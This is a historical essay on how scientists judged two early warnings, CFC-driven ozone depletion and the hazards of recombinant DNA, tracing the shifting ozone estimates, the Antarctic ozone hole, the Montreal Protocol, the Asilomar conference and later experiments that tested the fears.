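In 1979, British government scientists published estimates close to the Academy's but were more cautious, doubting that such numbers meant much. That November, a minister told Parliament that the two groups had relied on similar evidence but differed in how confident they were in the result (Hansard, 1979). Developments over the next six years supported the British scientists' caution.

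### The hydroxyl problem

A group at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California recalculated two standard cases almost every year, using whatever reaction rates chemists then accepted. In one case, factories release CFCs indefinitely at the 1974 rate. In the other, a large fleet of supersonic aircraft emits nitric oxide at 20 kilometres. Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues collected the results in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of the 1985 international assessment. These are the values they quote for the eventual change in total ozone:

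| Year of calculation | CFCs | Supersonic aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | – | −10% |
| 1975 | −14% | – |
| 1977 | −7% | – |
| 1978 | – | +4% |
| 1979 | −19% | – |
| 1981 | −5% | −7% |
| 1984 | −4% | −12% |
| 1985 | −7% | −11% |

From 1977 on, whenever one estimate got worse the other usually got better. The rates of the chlorine and nitrogen loops themselves had hardly changed. Most of the movement came from new measurements of reactions that make or remove hydroxyl (OH), which affects the two pollutants in opposite ways:

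- OH + HCl → H₂O + Cl
- OH + NO₂ → HNO₃

Hydroxyl releases stored chlorine and turns an active nitrogen oxide into nitric acid, which does not attack ozone. If there is more hydroxyl at about 25 kilometres than chemists had thought, CFCs do more damage to ozone and aircraft exhaust does less.

Cicerone listed the main revisions. The first added chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which forms when ClO combines with NO₂ and keeps both from destroying ozone. Including it lowered the estimated ozone loss from CFCs. Chemists then found that HO₂, which is closely related to hydroxyl, reacts with nitric oxide much faster than they had assumed. That reaction makes hydroxyl, so the estimate for CFCs rose to its 1979 peak, and the aircraft appeared to do no harm.

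After 1979 the estimates moved in the opposite direction. New measurements showed that hydroxyl reacts faster with nitric acid, hydrogen peroxide, HO₂ and pernitric acid (HNO₄) than previously thought. They also showed that sunlight breaks up pernitric acid more slowly, which leaves more of it to consume hydroxyl. With less hydroxyl below 30 kilometres, the calculated ozone loss from CFCs dropped by about two-thirds.

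These revisions also changed how accurate the warning about supersonic aircraft appeared. In 1978 the best available calculation showed that a supersonic fleet would slightly increase ozone, and anyone who graded Harold Johnston's 1971 warning that year would have called it a false alarm. By 1985 the calculated loss was 11 percent, well within Johnston's own estimate of 13 percent, plus or minus 10, although the assumed fleets were not identical. The chemistry he had been nearly certain about held up throughout, but its calculated net effect on ozone changed sign twice.

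### A small difference between two large changes

The total was so sensitive because it was the difference between a loss and a gain. Chlorine destroys ozone mostly in the upper stratosphere. More ultraviolet light then reaches lower levels, where it splits oxygen and makes new ozone, which offsets part of the loss.

In February 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* described one of the Livermore calculations, which had a 30 percent loss in the upper stratosphere and a 10 percent gain lower down, where there is more ozone. The net loss was only 2 percent, which implies that the upper region holds about 30 percent of the ozone. If the gain below were 5 percent instead of 10, the net loss would be 5.5 percent. A modest error about the lower stratosphere could therefore almost triple the estimated net loss, even if the figure for the upper stratosphere was exactly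 right.

Scientists were much surer about the upper stratosphere than about total ozone. Six groups, one of them at DuPont, contributed model runs to the 1985 assessment. With CFC emissions held at the 1980 rate, every reported result showed a final loss of more than half the ozone at 40 kilometres. Cicerone had written in the 1982 appendix that there was "no serious doubt" about a strong effect at that height, but that nobody could say with much confidence what would happen to the total. He thought researchers had focused too narrowly on the total, which presumably interested them because it determines how much ultraviolet light reaches the ground.

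The low estimates also assumed that emissions would stay constant, but production was growing by about 10 percent a year in the mid-1980s. In one model, raising stratospheric chlorine to 8 parts per billion reduced total ozone by 2.9 percent, but raising it to 15 parts per billion reduced it by 17.8 percent. Nitrogen oxides normally restrain chlorine by locking it up as chlorine nitrate. Once there is about as much chlorine as nitrogen, most of the nitrogen is locked up and the rest of the chlorine can destroy ozone. Other models showed a milder version of this effect, and two-dimensional models, which include latitude, hardly showed it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 1985 that growth of 2.5 percent a year would destroy 26 percent of the ozone by 2075, though many scientists thought its projections were too high.

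The Livermore group also left some extreme possibilities out of its formal error analysis. The group ran its model repeatedly with randomly drawn reaction rates to see how far errors in those rates could shift the result. Before calculating the spread, they removed two pairs of runs with extremely large ozone losses. This was reasonable, because those runs also had far less nitrogen than anyone had measured in the real stratosphere. Still, the remaining 98 pairs show a narrower range of possible outcomes than the full set would have.

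### Chlorine monoxide

While the estimates moved up and down, the evidence for the mechanism kept improving. By 1980, James Anderson and his colleagues had filled the largest gap in the 1975 evidence by using balloons to measure ClO, along with free chlorine atoms, in the stratosphere. Their instrument lit the air at a wavelength that chlorine atoms absorb and re-emit, and measured the light they re-emitted.

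Cicerone concluded that field measurements had in general confirmed every element of Molina and Rowland's hypothesis, though they had not confirmed the amounts. The models of the late 1970s contained more ClO below 30 kilometres than Anderson found. The revisions that removed hydroxyl also brought the calculated ClO down closer to the measurements, which gave scientists an independent reason to prefer the lower estimates of ozone loss. When Cicerone wrote, scientists had still not detected several of the models' other compounds in the stratosphere, including chlorine nitrate and pernitric acid.

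The ClO measurements were strong evidence that the chlorine cycle occurred outside the laboratory. They could not settle whether the final ozone loss would be 5 percent or 15, which was by then the main question.

### The spray-can ban and its critics

The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but it did not ban them in refrigeration, foams or solvents. Few other countries followed. World production fell for a while and then grew again as those other uses expanded, according to NRDC, the environmental group that had petitioned for the ban. By the late 1980s production had reached about 2 billion pounds a year.

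When the Academy published its estimate of 2 to 4 percent in 1984, The Christian Science Monitor concluded that the United States had acted "more out of fear than foresight". The editors pointed out that no expert had claimed substantial proof of harm, and that supporters of the ban had called it prudent. The editors thought research was now weakening the case for the ban, and that governments should not hastily ban a useful product.

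The editors were right that the science was immature. Chemists had not measured some of the reaction rates even in the laboratory. But the editors started their history at the peak, with an "alarming forecast" of 15 to 18 percent that came a year after the government imposed the ban. The Academy's estimate at the time of the ban was 7.5 percent. The editorial therefore made the estimates appear to fall steadily, when they had gone up and down.

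The editors also quoted the Academy's 1982 warning that there might be surprises in the chemistry, and took it as a reason to wait. But a surprise could just as well have made the loss larger. Even the low estimate, a loss of 2 to 4 percent, would mean 24,000 to 120,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, if the Academy was right in 1982 that each 1 percent loss adds 12,000 to 30,000. Whether that justified a ban depends on what the ban cost, which the editorial does not mention.

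Manufacturers drew a conclusion similar to the editors'. In *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985), a summary of the industry's $17 million research programme, they accepted that the theory deserved "serious concern" but held that there was time to do the necessary experiments "without significant risk" to the population. The summary is dated 1 June 1985, two weeks after *Nature* published a paper that made it hard to believe that there was time.

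### The ozone hole

Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey measured ozone from the ground in Antarctica, where the record went back to the 1950s. They found that ozone had dropped sharply every spring since the late 1970s. By October 1985 it was about 45 percent below the level in the rest of the world.

An American satellite had been passing over the same region. Donald Heath of NASA, who ran one of its instruments, told the Los Angeles Times that his team had thought the instrument was faulty because its readings were so low. The British paper persuaded them that the data were right.

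No model had shown anything like the ozone hole. Rowland called that the most ominous thing about it and said, "The chemistry's not there." Nearly all the calculations implied that ozone worldwide should have fallen by about half a percent by 1986, too little to distinguish from natural variability.

Heath also reported a loss of about 1.5 percent a year over the latitudes of the United States between 1978 and 1984, some of it due to a volcanic eruption and the solar cycle. That figure was far too high, since ground stations later showed a decline of only 1.7 to 3.0 percent for the whole period from 1969 to 1986 in the middle and higher northern latitudes, after allowing for natural cycles. This loss had seemed plausible, while another that the satellite measured correctly had seemed incredible, so scientists had good reason to want a second kind of instrument in both cases.

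### What the models lacked

The models of 1985 contained only reactions between gases. In those models most of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere sits in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which leave ozone alone and barely react with each other. Over Antarctica in winter, however, the air circles the pole in darkness, cut off from warmer air, and cools to about −80 °C. Water and nitric acid then freeze into thin clouds, and the two chlorine compounds react quickly on the surface of the cloud particles:

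- ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid stays in the particles, leaving little reactive nitrogen in the air to turn active chlorine back into chlorine nitrate. The Cl₂ builds up harmlessly until the sun returns in spring and splits it into chlorine atoms, which start to destroy ozone.

The loop that Molina and Rowland had described needs loose oxygen atoms to complete each round, and there are very few of them so low in the atmosphere. A different loop takes over, in which ClO reacts with itself:

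- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ (twice)
- ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
- Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

The second step needs two ClO molecules to meet, so doubling the ClO makes it four times as fast. This is why the loss is so abrupt where chlorine is abundant and almost absent elsewhere. The Arctic also has such clouds, but its winters are usually milder and the winds circling the pole break up earlier.

Researchers had come close to finding this chemistry earlier. Block and colleagues list a laboratory study in which John Birks tested the reaction of chlorine nitrate with hydrogen chloride on walls coated with sulphuric acid, which resembles ordinary stratospheric droplets. He found the reaction too slow to matter, but the clouds over the pole have a different surface. In 1984 the industry began funding a project to measure the same reaction between gases. Solid surfaces had sped up the reaction in earlier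 experiments, as cloud particles were doing over Antarctica, but the researchers treated this effect as "interference" and planned to use very large chambers to minimize it.

The ozone hole therefore supported the main claim of the 1974 warning but not its details. Molina and Rowland had correctly identified the pollutant and predicted that it would destroy ozone. However, they had expected a slow worldwide loss at high altitude, and the first dramatic damage appeared at lower altitude, over one pole, for a few weeks each year.

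### The flights of 1987

In 1986 the cloud reactions were one of three explanations for the ozone hole. Some meteorologists thought that air with little ozone was rising from below and pushing the ozone-rich air aside. Others suspected the sun, which had been very active around 1980 and might have produced extra nitrogen oxides. If the sun was responsible, the air inside the hole should contain a lot of nitrogen oxides. If air was rising, it should carry gases from the lower atmosphere. If chlorine was responsible, there should be a lot of ClO and hardly any nitrogen oxides.

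In August and September 1987, NASA flew a converted spy plane carrying one of Anderson's ClO instruments from Punta Arenas in southern Chile into the edge of the hole. Nitrogen oxides were scarce, and the mix of other gases showed that the air had sunk over the winter instead of rising. ClO was more than a hundred times as abundant there as at middle latitudes.

The order of events was the most convincing part of the evidence. In late August, ClO already rose sharply as the plane crossed into the cold air, but ozone was about the same on both sides. By mid-September, ozone had collapsed inside the cold air, and in the boundary region it dipped wherever ClO rose, even in patches a few kilometres wide. Either result alone might have had another explanation, but together they made it very difficult to attribute the hole to anything except chlorine, most of which came from industry.

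### What governments knew when they signed

In March 1985, two months before the British paper appeared, 43 countries met in Vienna. The United States had hoped for an international ban on CFC sprays, but the countries agreed only to study the problem and meet again in 1987.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still studying the Antarctic ozone hole. It committed industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it over about a decade. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. Governments would review the science at least every four years and could tighten the limits.

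By that date scientists had firmly established that CFCs accumulate, that they break up in the stratosphere, and that their chlorine then takes part in reactions that destroy ozone. They broadly agreed that continued growth in emissions would cause a serious loss. They had not established what caused the hole, and the negotiators had deliberately left it out of their discussions. No one had shown that ozone was declining worldwide, and estimates of the eventual loss at constant emissions still varied by a factor of two.

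The aircraft team announced its first findings two weeks later. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed from ground-station records that ozone had fallen over the Northern Hemisphere, and that winter losses were larger than the models had predicted. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In practice, the "reputable evidence" it had asked for in 1975 meant a measured fall in ozone, not just the detection of ClO.

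The original limits were too weak. Halving emissions only halves the concentration the gas eventually reaches, which would still have been well above the 1987 level. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000 in industrial countries and by 2010 elsewhere, and they later brought the 2000 deadline forward.

Scientists have estimated what the treaty prevented by modeling a world without it. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues modeled a world in which CFC production grew by 3 percent a year. It lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. The EPA has estimated that the treaty and its amendments will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

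Such figures are only as reliable as their assumption about what people would otherwise have done. Three percent growth was a reasonable forecast for the 1980s, but it is hard to imagine production growing at that rate for eighty years while the ozone layer visibly disappeared. The comparison shows more about how dangerous the chemicals were than about how much the diplomats achieved.

### How early the loss could have been found

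In the 1970s both sides assumed that the ozone loss was too small to detect, which was true of total ozone. Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, asked whether it would also have been true at each height if modern satellites had existed in 1950.

They used 16 runs of a model that combines atmosphere, ocean and chemistry. All the runs had the same history of emissions, volcanoes and sunlight from 1950 to 2014, but each began from a slightly different state, so the weather differed. The average of the 16 shows the response to outside influences, because the random weather mostly cancels. What remains in each run after subtracting the average is natural variability. For every place and height they then calculated:

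signal-to-noise ratio = trend in the average ÷ standard deviation of the leftover trends

They counted the loss as detectable from the first year in which this ratio passed 1.96, the usual 95 percent threshold, and stayed above it until 2000. The earliest date was 1957, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics, where natural variability was unusually small, although losses were larger elsewhere. The date was about 1959 for the upper stratosphere as a whole, about 1968 for the middle and about 1976 for the lower. By 1974, when Molina and Rowland published, the loss may have been detectable through nearly all of the upper stratosphere.

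At every latitude, the natural variability of total ozone between 1950 and 1960 was at least twice as large as the calculated loss, so even a perfect instrument that measured only total ozone would not have detected the loss.

Carbon tetrachloride, not CFCs, was the main cause of the early loss. American industry had used this solvent widely since the 1930s, and it supplied about 69 percent of the human contribution to ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in 1950 and 56 percent in 1960. Someone who had detected a decline in 1957 and looked for the cause would have needed to identify carbon tetrachloride rather than the CFCs that Rowland later studied.

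The date of 1957 is somewhat generous. Guan and colleagues removed the effect of the solar cycle, which they estimated from the years 1950 to 1990, so an observer in 1957 could not have done the same. With the solar cycle left in, the earliest date is 1963. The requirement that the signal persist until 2000 also depends on hindsight. The result rests mainly on one model, because the comparison runs from other models start in 1960. The satellite record begins in 2004 and is too short to test how much ozone varies naturally over 15 years, so that estimate also comes from models. In the upper stratosphere, however, the model's year-to-year variability closely matches the satellite's.

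These limits affect the date more than the general point, since even 1963 is eleven years before the warning. Nobody had observed a loss by 1975 partly because nobody was measuring ozone well enough at the height where the theory predicted the largest change. The Academy's 1984 report recommended instruments that could measure ozone at 40 kilometres to within a few percent.

### Recovery

The same method shows that ozone is clearly recovering in the upper stratosphere. Satellite measurements from 2005 to 2019 show an increase there about ten times as large as natural variability would explain. In the middle stratosphere, the increase is statistically significant at the 90 percent confidence level but not at the 95 percent level.

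The 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme projected that if countries keep to the treaty, total ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Recovery is slow because the gases take so long to break down, as Molina and Rowland had calculated. In the lower stratosphere, which holds much of the ozone, Guan and colleagues found no statistically significant recovery in the global average, in either the model or the satellite record.

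## Recombinant DNA: a warning with no data on harm

Molina and Rowland could calculate an ozone loss because chemists had measured most of the reactions involved. The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA that summer had no such measurements. They could describe how an experiment might cause disease, but nobody had seen it happen.

### A graduate student's plan

The worry began with a monkey virus called SV40. Researchers isolated it in 1960 and soon found that cells infected with it cause tumours in hamsters. It also makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells. By then several million people had received polio vaccine that might contain it, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in monkey kidney cells. Fredrickson, who issued the American safety rules as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), tells this history in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

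Biologists valued the virus SV40 because it is small and carries its genes into animal cells. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford wanted to use it to deliver bacterial genes to those cells. In December 1970 his graduate student Janet Mertz began working on the reverse, putting SV40's genes into bacteria. She planned to join the virus's DNA to a plasmid, one of the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to each other, and put the result into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. As the bacteria multiplied, they would copy the virus's genes for her to study. This step was the project's main purpose, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), which reconstructs the project from Mertz's recollections and Berg's papers. The National Library of Medicine, by contrast, writes that Berg had not planned to put the molecules into bacteria.

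Mertz described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so bacteria that escaped from the laboratory might carry a cancer-causing gene from person to person. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

Berg at first saw no real danger, but he asked other scientists, and some thought nobody should go beyond a certain point until they knew more. Within months he postponed the step involving *E. coli*. Mertz had already told him she would not pursue it, partly because genetic engineering itself made her uneasy. In 1972 she found a much easier way to join SV40 to a plasmid. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had put the product into *E. coli*, she said she had sterilized it instead.

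In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to discuss tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any of the viruses they reviewed had caused cancer in people. Cancer rates among recipients of the contaminated vaccine looked normal, although nobody had yet done a proper study. Francis Black of Yale argued that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, disagreed because the people who died might have had no part in the work or share in the credit. At about the same time Berg had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them had been exposed to the virus, but none was ill.

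### An easier method

The method Mertz had found used an enzyme called EcoRI, which came from Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco. EcoRI cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs and leaves short "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it has cut will join. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist, used it to combine two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics, and the combined plasmid multiplied in *E. coli*.

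Boyer described this result in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, and someone in the audience called out that scientists could now combine any DNA. That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, one of them Edward Ziff, asked the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour, the scientists still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem.

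The Singer-Söll letter, published in *Science* that September, warned that the new hybrids might have "biological activity of unpredictable nature" and might endanger laboratory workers and the public. It gave no example of harm, because there was none. The Spectator (1973) reported on Ziff's worries in October and noted that he was careful to call the risks hypothetical.

In the same month, another of Berg's students, John Morrow, working with Cohen and Boyer, got *E. coli* to copy frog DNA. The bacteria also transcribed it into RNA, the first step towards making a protein. Yi argues that this experiment changed opinion more than the earlier ones did. It suggested that dangerous genes could cross between species and that bacteria could become factories for drugs.

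### The chain of events that biologists feared

For an experiment to cause an epidemic, several things had to happen in turn. The table sets out the usual version of the fear.

| Link | Known in 1974 | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria escape from the laboratory | Researchers drew up cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged tubes, centrifuges gave off a mist of bacteria, and Berg's staff had antibodies to SV40 | How often bacteria with new DNA would get out |
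| They survive in someone's gut | *E. coli* is a normal gut bacterium, but the laboratory strain, K-12, came from a patient in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since | Whether K-12 could still live in people, and whether new DNA would help or weaken it |
| They pass the new genes on | Some plasmids move easily between bacteria | How often K-12 would pass on its plasmids in the gut |
| The genes cause disease | SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, but nobody had linked it to cancer in people | Whether bacteria carrying viral or animal genes could infect or harm an animal |

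Some of the feared outcomes required fewer steps. Escaped bacteria that made a toxin themselves could do harm without passing on any genes.

Escape was the best-supported link, because many molecular biologists had trained as chemists or physicists and had little practice with dangerous microbes. The last link was the weakest, because it depended on what a tumour virus's genes would do inside a bacterium, which nobody had tested.

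This settled little. If each of the four links had a 10 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 1 in 10,000 chance. If each had a 50 percent chance, the whole chain would have a 1 in 16 chance. In 1974 nobody could say which estimate was closer, or whether both were far too high. The risk also grew with the number of experiments, and EcoRI had made such experiments easy. At 1 in 10,000 per experiment, 10,000 independent experiments would have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one outbreak.

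### The letter of July 1974

The Academy asked Berg to lead its response, and on 17 April 1974 he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Norton Zinder, one of the six, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments. The letter they produced, which presented the danger as potential, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of work:

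- making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, where the strain did not already have it
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA

Mertz's plan clearly fell under the second heading. Morrow's frog experiment did not, and the letter asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" plans to join animal DNA to plasmids or phages (viruses that infect bacteria). It also asked the director of the NIH to set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

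Bacteriologists were divided over the letter. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a British public health laboratory, wrote to *Nature* that it could have been less pompous. He had some reason to be annoyed, because *Nature*'s version had left out a word and so appeared to ban research he had done for years. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama thought the letter did not go far enough. He stopped his own plasmid experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum describing how *E. coli* might become dangerous.

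### Asilomar, February 1975

The international meeting opened at Asilomar on 24 February 1975, with about 90 American scientists, 60 from other countries and 16 journalists. David Baltimore of MIT told the participants to focus on the hazards more than the benefits. He said there was nobody else to turn to if they could not agree.

Three working groups had prepared reports. The group on plasmids and phages wrote a long document with detailed restrictions. The group on animal viruses wrote two pages, concluding that most experiments could go ahead under existing rules for tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, refused to sign and wrote a separate page asking that such work wait for safer host organisms. The next day the virus group issued a unanimous new version that supported safer hosts as well as laboratory barriers. The third group, on DNA from animals and other complex organisms,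 struggled because finding out whether there was a hazard required the experiments it thought most hazardous.

Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, proposed solving this problem by breeding bacteria and plasmids that could not live outside the laboratory, instead of relying on walls and air filters. The idea was not new, but Brenner persuaded the meeting to take it seriously, and that night a group of phage specialists stayed up designing a safer phage.

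On the third evening, lawyers explained that researchers could face lawsuits for negligence and that the secretary of labor might set the rules. Fredrickson believes that this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves. The organizers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants argued over it until lunchtime. Berg then called for a show of hands, and only four or five people voted against the statement.

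### Containment in place of a halt

The final version of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is based on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk "as closely as possible", and it defines four levels of containment.

| Level of risk | Main precautions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
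| Low | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes, or from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure lower than outside, weakened hosts | DNA from animal viruses or from mammals |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested hosts | Some experiments that could make a microbe much more dangerous |

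A few experiments stayed off limits: those using DNA from highly dangerous organisms, those using toxin genes, and those growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

A set of conditions had thus replaced the halt. The experiment Berg had shelved in 1971 could go ahead at the moderate level once someone had bred suitably weakened bacteria. The organizers called their assignments provisional and expected that many of the hazards might prove smaller or less likely than they seemed.

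Some assignments were based on very little evidence. Berg and colleagues ranked DNA from mammals as riskier than DNA from frogs because warm-blooded animals seemed more likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. In 1969 two researchers at the National Cancer Institute had proposed that all vertebrates inherit dormant virus genes that can cause cancer. The worry was reasonable, but it meant that a hypothesis about cancer helped determine the precautions for a large class of ordinary experiments.

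In 1976 the NIH turned the scheme into formal guidelines, which assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. At EK1, researchers could use ordinary K-12. At EK2, they had to use a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and at EK3 they also had to confirm its safety by feeding it to animals.

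A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so if a millilitre of EK2 bacteria spilled, about ten would survive on average. Ten litres would leave about 100,000 survivors, which helps explain why the Asilomar statement treated large cultures as a separate danger. Biological containment also kept working after a spill, when a safety cabinet no longer could. However, Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for an AI safety institute, that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers had believed.

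### Opponents and critics

The opponents at Asilomar did not share a single argument. Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but on the second day he called for an end to the moratorium without the categorical restrictions that the plasmid group wanted. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. It was a fair question, since the meeting had heard little new evidence. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, feared that the recommendations would harden into law. Cohen, another signatory of the letter, objected to the vote itself, because Berg had asked people to approve a statement whose final wording they had not seen. (Grace describes all three men as Nobel laureates, but this is wrong for Stanley N. Cohen, who shares his name with a biochemist who won the prize in 1986.)

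Anderson questioned the plasmid group's expertise. He asked for a show of hands on who had experience with microbes that cause epidemics, and the members admitted that they had too little. He and a British colleague, William Smith, also presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. This evidence directly addressed the third link of the chain. The plasmid group's report had covered the same question, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for anyone to think the question through.

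Other critics thought the meeting was too narrow. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, complained that it was organized around experiments that scientists "were particularly interested in doing". The discussions therefore left out commercial uses and misuse. The organizers had deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Some narrowing was probably necessary for 150 people to agree on anything in four days, but there was already commercial interest in the technology. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg knew about the effort.

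An activist group called Science for the People sent the conference an open letter, which argued that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss it. The group's *Gene Implantation* argued that the benefits would be worth just as much if they arrived in 25 years instead of 20. This is a poor argument as it stands, because someone who needs a treatment in year 21 would go without it. The group's point about incentives is stronger. Its *Dealing With Experts* observed that scientists whose careers depend on exploiting a discovery quickly may weigh the risks differently from everyone else. But the same scientists had stopped their own work for seven months, so career incentives had not entirely determined what they did.

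### Congress, Cambridge and K-12

The new NIH committee met the day after Asilomar and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The 1976 guidelines that followed were mandatory only for institutions with federal funding. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, many of which would have covered industry, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

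*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council called in 1976 for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT. The council appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. One board in a university town is limited evidence about the public in general, but it reached much the same conclusion as the scientists had, which weakens the claim that people outside the field could not judge the issue.

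In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether E. coli K-12 could become dangerous. They concluded that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Most laboratories used K-12, so this ruled out the first step by which most experiments could have produced a dangerous bacterium. The conclusion did not cover other host bacteria or the risk that viral DNA might act without a living bacterium.

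### The signatories change their minds

Three months later, several scientists who had signed the 1974 letter were preparing to say publicly that they now saw the risks differently. Berg (1977) wrote to Daniel Nathans of Johns Hopkins on 13 September, enclosing four versions of a joint statement. Cohen and David Hogness had already contributed drafts, while Zinder wanted to wait. One version, *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)*, says that three years of experiments had brought "a striking change" in their assessment. It says their original fear that bacteria would spread the new DNA was premature and probably unwarranted.

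These papers contain drafts of the letter but no signed version. Berg thought the letter might be unnecessary because Senator Edward Kennedy was reportedly withdrawing his bill. Later, Nathans was still questioning passages in what he called the "proposed letter". The letter is therefore safer to cite as evidence of what Berg and some of his colleagues thought than as a declaration by all eleven signatories.

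The draft was also an argument against legislation, which was a reason to stress good news. By about that time, researchers had completed more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA and seen no harm. If each had carried a 2 percent chance of causing a visible outbreak, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 percent. If the true risk was 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be about 78 percent. The clean record ruled out a large immediate danger, but not a small one, and three years was far too short to reveal an increase in cancer. The evidence that K-12 does not colonize the gut was more useful, because it gave a reason to expect no harm.

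The NIH first relaxed its rules in December 1978, a year and a half after Falmouth. Before doing so, officials held more meetings on viruses and plant diseases, mailed the proposal to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. The new guidelines lowered the containment requirements for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. They also set up a procedure for further changes and required the committees that oversaw the work to include outsiders. The NIH then revised the rules about every three months, mostly to loosen them.

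### The polyoma experiments

By the end of the 1970s biologists had also tested the fear about tumour viruses. A group at the NIH that included Mark Israel, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin worked with polyoma, a tumour virus that infects mice. A mouse virus was a good choice because the researchers could give it to its natural host, which nobody could do with a human virus.

Israel, Chan and colleagues first measured how infectious the virus's DNA was without any bacteria. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979), they reported that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, though a thousandth of a microgram or less was typically enough to infect a mouse. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

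In the main experiments, published in 1979, the researchers joined polyoma DNA to plasmids and phages, grew the products in *E. coli*, and tested whether they could infect mice. No intact recombinant plasmid caused an infection. The most active phage construct was at least ten million times less infectious than the virus and at least a hundred times less infectious than injected viral DNA. A likely reason is that bacterial DNA in a plasmid interrupts the viral DNA, which is normally a closed ring. A mouse cell would have to cut out the viral part and rejoin its ends before it could make any virus.

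For this virus, putting the genes into bacteria made them much less dangerous than the virus that laboratories already handled. The experiment could have produced an alarming result, so it was a real test of the warning, and its findings contradicted the warning.

Other results were less reassuring, because a virus's genes can cause cancer without producing an infection. *Interrupting the early region of polyoma virus DNA enhances tumorigenicity* (1979) reports that viral DNA cut in the region coding for one of the virus's proteins, the large T antigen, caused markedly more tumours in newborn hamsters than uncut DNA did. Light, Chowdhury and colleagues (1980), in *A cloned polyoma DNA fragment representing the 5' half*, found that a fragment grown in a plasmid could also cause tumours. *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments* reports that plasmids carrying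 the entire polyoma genome, or one large piece of it, efficiently turned cultured rat cells into tumour-like cells.

These findings support the last link in the chain more than the infection tests do, because a plasmid that cannot infect a mouse may still carry a working cancer gene. But in the hamster and rat-cell studies the researchers delivered purified DNA directly, which gut bacteria would have no obvious way to do. The results were a good reason to handle purified tumour-virus DNA carefully but a much weaker reason to fear an epidemic.

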